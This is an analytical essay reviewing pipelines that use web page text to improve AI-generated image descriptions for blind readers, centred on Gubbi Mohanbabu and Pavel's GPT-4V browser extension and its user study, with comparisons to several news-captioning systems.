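The definition of proximity seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it is the distance from the centre of the image to the nearest edge of the text, divided by the distance to the furthest text on the page. This would give the furthest text the highest value. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel presumably meant the reverse, so the examples here use nearness, which is one minus that fraction. A caption with a nearness of 0.95, a layout value of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.30 then gets

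$$0.55 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.30 \approx 0.71$$

A distant advertisement with values of 0.10, 0.9 and 0.15 gets 0.20. With the definition as printed, the caption would get 0.21 and the advertisement 0.64.

Even when it includes nearness, the score separates a caption from the article less well on long pages. Suppose the caption is 300 pixels from the centre of the photograph and a paragraph of the article is 1,500 pixels away. If the furthest text is 2,000 pixels away, the caption scores 0.33 higher than the paragraph, other things being equal. If a long comment section puts the furthest text at 10,000 pixels, the difference shrinks to 0.07.

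CLIP may not make up for this. In *Focus! Relevant and Sufficient Context Selection for News Image Captioning*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned CLIP on news captions because sentences from articles differ so much from the texts it was trained on. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel mention no such step. CLIP also compares the text with the picture without information about why the picture is on the page, which is why Kreiss and colleagues object to using such scores to evaluate image descriptions.

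The pipeline uses CLIP similarity mainly to rank the text. At this stage it discards only pieces that score below 0.001, which are mostly navigation links and advertisements. Nearly all of a news article could remain, so scoring alone would probably not have stopped GPT-4V from summarising it.

### From an article to a list of visible things

The next steps withhold the article at first, so the model can't summarise it yet. GPT-4 receives only the page's address, which may contain a few words of the headline but not the story, and infers the site's type and purpose. For a page on people.com, it returned "celebrity news and entertainment content". GPT-4V then receives the picture and this purpose, and describes the visual details of whatever is in focus.

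The published example uses a portrait of the Obama family in front of cherry trees. The first description mentions four people, the blossoms, a young woman's blue dotted dress and a man's dark suit, but no names.

GPT-4V now receives the picture and the text of the page. It has to find words that refer to something visible and return each one with what it refers to. In the example, it paired "Barack" with "man in the middle with a tie" and gave the pair a score of 0.53, the score of the text "Barack" came from. It also extracts such words from the title, the alt text and its own first description.

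This step probably does the most to prevent summaries. The model still has the whole article in its input, but it must output a list of pairs, and most of a news story doesn't match anything visible in the image. For instance, a portrait of a defendant would contain nothing to pair with a sentence about the court ruling. The later steps work from the list, so the model no longer has the article when it writes the final description.

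GPT-4V then merges entries that refer to the same thing and removes those already marked "none" or "not present". Although it also receives the picture at this step, the prompt doesn't tell it to compare the remaining entries with the picture again. If the model has wrongly matched a word to something visible, the error will probably survive.

At least one phrase did get through this pipeline, which produced the description of Billie Eilish's awards as a symbol of "a brand transformation". The model wrote that description from only the picture and the list, so the phrase had presumably passed both the extraction and the filter.

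The pipeline replaces people's names with letters before the final description is generated and restores them afterwards, a workaround that has little to do with summaries. For the description, the model is instructed to use every word on the list and prioritise those with higher scores, so a wrong entry is likely to end up in the description.

The model sometimes ignores the names, so the pipeline runs this stage three times and has GPT-4V choose the best version based on the number of visual details, the number of names and objectivity. According to the appendix, the model receives only the three descriptions when choosing, not the picture. It can't check the details, so it may favour a version that has more invented ones. Finally, the model shortens the chosen description.

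The result for the family portrait includes all four people's names, what each is wearing and their location in the Rose Garden of the White House. However, the page's alt text already included the names and the garden, so the example doesn't show that the pipeline can find such facts in an article.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel leave tests of the separate steps to future work. The pipeline may not have been necessary, since GPT-4V's descriptions from the page's HTML scored about as well in their evaluation. A simple test of the list would give the model the same selected text and instruction twice, with the text once as whole sentences and once as word pairs. If the model summarised only the sentences, the list would be responsible for the difference. If it summarised neither, a clearer prompt or the selection of text might be enough.

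### The study with blind participants

Twelve people took part in the study, seven totally blind and five with some light perception. All often used AI tools to describe images. For each of six pictures, they first explored the web page for two minutes. They then received one description made from the image alone and one from the pipeline, in varying order and without labels, and rated both from 1 to 5.

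| Mean rating | Image alone | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 3.48 | 4.125 |
| How well they could imagine the picture | 3.33 | 4.08 |
| Relevance | 3.79 | 4.09 |
| Plausibility | 3.27 | 3.75 |

All four differences were statistically significant, and participants preferred the pipeline's description 76% of the time. Each participant then chose two pictures from any website. They preferred the pipeline's description for 16 of these 24 pictures and the image-only description for five. This time the descriptions were labelled, so participants' expectations may have affected these preferences.

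Relevance improved the least, although the main purpose of adding context was to make descriptions more relevant. People's ability to imagine the picture improved the most. Their comments suggest this was partly because the pipeline used people's names and specific terms, such as "Himalayas" instead of "mountain range".

The results are good evidence that page text can improve descriptions, but not that this pipeline is the best way to supply it, because participants never compared its descriptions with ones made from the page's HTML. Participants might have liked descriptions from a single clear prompt just as much.

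Selection can also remove details that some people find useful. Ten participants preferred the pipeline's description of a sofa for sale, which concentrated on the sofa. The other two liked learning about the rest of the room, which could help them decide whether to buy the sofa. One said the room showed how the sofa might go with other furniture.

Another picture came from an article about a "protective" gesture by Prince Harry towards Meghan Markle. The pipeline's short description gave their names and clothes but left out that they were walking side by side, which the image-only description included. Three participants missed having this kind of information. The list pairs words with separate people and objects, so it is poorly suited to recording what people are doing together, which may explain the omission. The model also had the picture, but the instruction to use every word on the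 list may have left less room for the action in a short description.

### Filling names into a template

Earlier systems for captioning news photographs restricted the article's role even more. Biten, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images*, trained a model to write caption templates with gaps, such as "PERSON_ taught in ORGANIZATION_ in DATE_". The system then filled each gap with a name or date of the right type from the article. In one version, the model wrote the template from the picture alone, so it could not summarise the article, which supplied only names, dates and similar items.

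The difficulty was choosing the right names. In the best version, which also used the article when writing the template, only about 9% of the inserted names exactly matched one in the journalist's caption, and about 21% matched at least partly. A name that doesn't match isn't always wrong, since the journalist may have left it out. When twenty people compared captions from this version and the picture-only template, they judged this version's closer to the journalist's in only 53% of cases.

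When a sentence contained several people, the system inserted their names in the order they appeared. This can easily give a person the wrong name, which is worse for a blind reader than "a woman". Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's pipeline matches each name to a visible person before the description is written. They found no misplaced names in their evaluation, but it covered only 24 images, and they warn that errors may occur with large groups or pages that mention many people.

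### Selecting sentences from the article

Zhou and colleagues kept whole sentences from the article but selected them more carefully. Their fine-tuned CLIP ranked the sentences by similarity to the photograph. They took the names of people, organisations and places from the top two. They then used a program that detects relations between names to add related dates and other facts, such as the year a person started a business. The captioning model received the article's title and first paragraph, followed by the sentences with these names and facts.

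They tested several selections on NYTimes800k, the collection of New York Times photographs mentioned earlier. The table gives CIDEr scores and the share of names in the output that also appear in the journalist's caption.

| Text given to the captioning model | CIDEr | Matching names |
|---|---|---|
| The 512 tokens nearest the photograph | 54.4 | 24.6% |
| The ten sentences that CLIP ranked highest | 57.5 | 25.7% |
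| Selection by names of people, organisations and places | 59.4 | 28.4% |
| The full selection | 63.6 | 29.8% |
| Selection by the names in the journalist's caption | 84.5 | 39.8% |

The last row is a thought experiment, since a real system wouldn't have the journalist's caption, but it shows how much news captions could improve with better selection. Adding CLIP's top sentences without regard to names helped much less, partly because news captions also need dates and other facts the image doesn't show.

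For image descriptions, however, a higher score does not always mean a better description. One photograph accompanied an article about a home baker who was suing New Jersey's health department. The journalist's caption describes her dipping cake pops in white chocolate. Given the text nearest the photograph, the model wrote clumsily about cake pops. Given the selected sentences, it named her correctly but identified her as a plaintiff in the lawsuit and didn't mention cake.

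In another example, about a train accident in Philadelphia, selection helped the model identify the engineer involved. Without it, the model briefly summarised the story, writing that the derailed train had killed eight people. The new caption names the engineer, but it still reports the accident and does not describe the photograph.

Selecting relevant sentences is therefore not enough to prevent a summary, because the model can summarise the selected sentences. Zhou and colleagues' method makes this more likely by always including the title and first paragraph, which they chose because these sum up the story. A tool for blind readers would do better to omit both, or to extract only their visible details, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel do with the title.

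### Systems from 2025

*Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Dao et al., 2025) also starts with a description made from the picture alone, but uses it to produce something close to an article summary. InstructBLIP describes the photograph, and the system splits the article into overlapping three-sentence passages. It keeps the five passages most similar to the description, plus the article's first three and last two sentences. A text-only language model then turns the description and the selected text into a caption of 300 to 350 words.

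The prompt ranks the news context above the visual details and specifies a mix of 70% article and 30% visual description. It also requires the caption to begin with "The image shows" and then connect the picture to the news immediately. A blind reader could easily mistake such a caption for a description, although most of it comes from the article. So writing a description from the picture first doesn't prevent summaries if the final instruction prioritises the article.

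Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version on whole articles. Its training error fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher value. They suggest that the long input contained too much irrelevant text. This is weak evidence that selecting text helps, because this version also had more trainable weights, and training error doesn't measure how well a caption describes its picture.

A simpler option is to keep the document in order and give the model only the text around each picture. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *RAG-Anything*, do this in a system for searching documents that contain text, images and tables. They divide a document into units $c_1, c_2, \dots$, such as paragraphs and figures, and describe the figure at position $j$ with its neighbours:

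$$C_j = \{c_k : |k - j| \leq \delta\}$$

If $\delta$ is 2, the model receives the two units before the picture and the two after it. Captions stay attached to their figures. Counting units avoids the problem of measuring distances on a long page, since a comment section at the bottom doesn't change which paragraphs are next to the picture.

The marker Kumar and colleagues put in the page text serves a similar purpose, but they supplied the text of the whole page. A small window leaves less text to summarise, but four paragraphs are still enough, and the window omits names and details that appear only elsewhere in the article. Guo and colleagues evaluate how well their system answers questions about documents, so their results don't show how often its image descriptions repeat the surrounding text.

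Alt Mate, a student project from the University of Washington's *Final Project Handin*, also gives the model only the text around the image, but as raw HTML. This is much easier to build than Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's pipeline, but the model could still repeat the markup. The tool automatically adds the generated alt text to the page's code, so a screen reader could read out a summary before anyone has checked it.

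### Delays and unsuitable pages

Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's extension typically takes 30 seconds to a minute to describe an image, probably because it uses eleven prompts and repeats part of the process three times. The delay may be acceptable for one photograph but not for a page with dozens of them. Newer models could be faster, and the extension stores finished descriptions so they load immediately the next time. It also describes an image only when the user clicks on it, which saves money but requires the user to decide which images are worth the wait.

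The pipeline works poorly when the page contains little text about the picture. A photographer's page may have almost no text, while a company's services page may use stock photographs only loosely related to its text. Scoring can't solve this, because some text will always be nearest to the picture even if none of it is relevant. Ideally, the extraction step would return an empty list for such text, and the model would rely on its first description of the picture. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel report that performance gets worse in these cases but don't measure by how much.

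Sending page text to an outside company also raises privacy concerns, because the extension gives OpenAI information about the page the user is visiting as well as the picture. This could matter a great deal more for a private family album than for a public news article. Participants often said they would prefer a model that runs on their own device, but such a model would be harder to combine with this long series of prompts.

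### Errors that the page seems to confirm

A description that agrees with the page can seem more trustworthy than it is. One participant trusted the pipeline's descriptions more because some of their details also appeared on the web page. But if the model took those details from the page, the agreement doesn't confirm them. Suppose a caption wrongly identifies a half-submerged car as a Ford Explorer. If the description repeats the mistake, the reader sees two matching statements that both come from the caption.

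Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel warn that errors taken from the page could therefore be riskier than details the model invents, even if there are fewer of them. The higher plausibility ratings don't show whether participants were right to trust the descriptions more, because the ratings measured belief, not accuracy. Two participants were suspicious of very detailed product descriptions because they knew from experience that AI tools invent details. This caution is useful, but it could also make readers doubt correct details taken from the page.

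Specific terms can cause problems even when they are correct. Two participants didn't know what a Grammy trophy looks like, so they wanted the description to also include "gramophone trophies" from the image-only version. The pipeline's long description explained the shape, but participants rarely opened the long versions. But a participant who worked in the car industry was very happy with the detailed description of two cars. How much terminology to take from a page therefore depends on the reader as well as the picture.

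The extension offers a partial safeguard by showing an image-only description alongside the one that uses the page. If only the second identifies the car as a Ford Explorer, the name may have come from the text. The comparison can't show whether the name is correct, and the image-only description may also contain errors. But readers could easily spot a summary of the article when it appears next to a description of the photograph.
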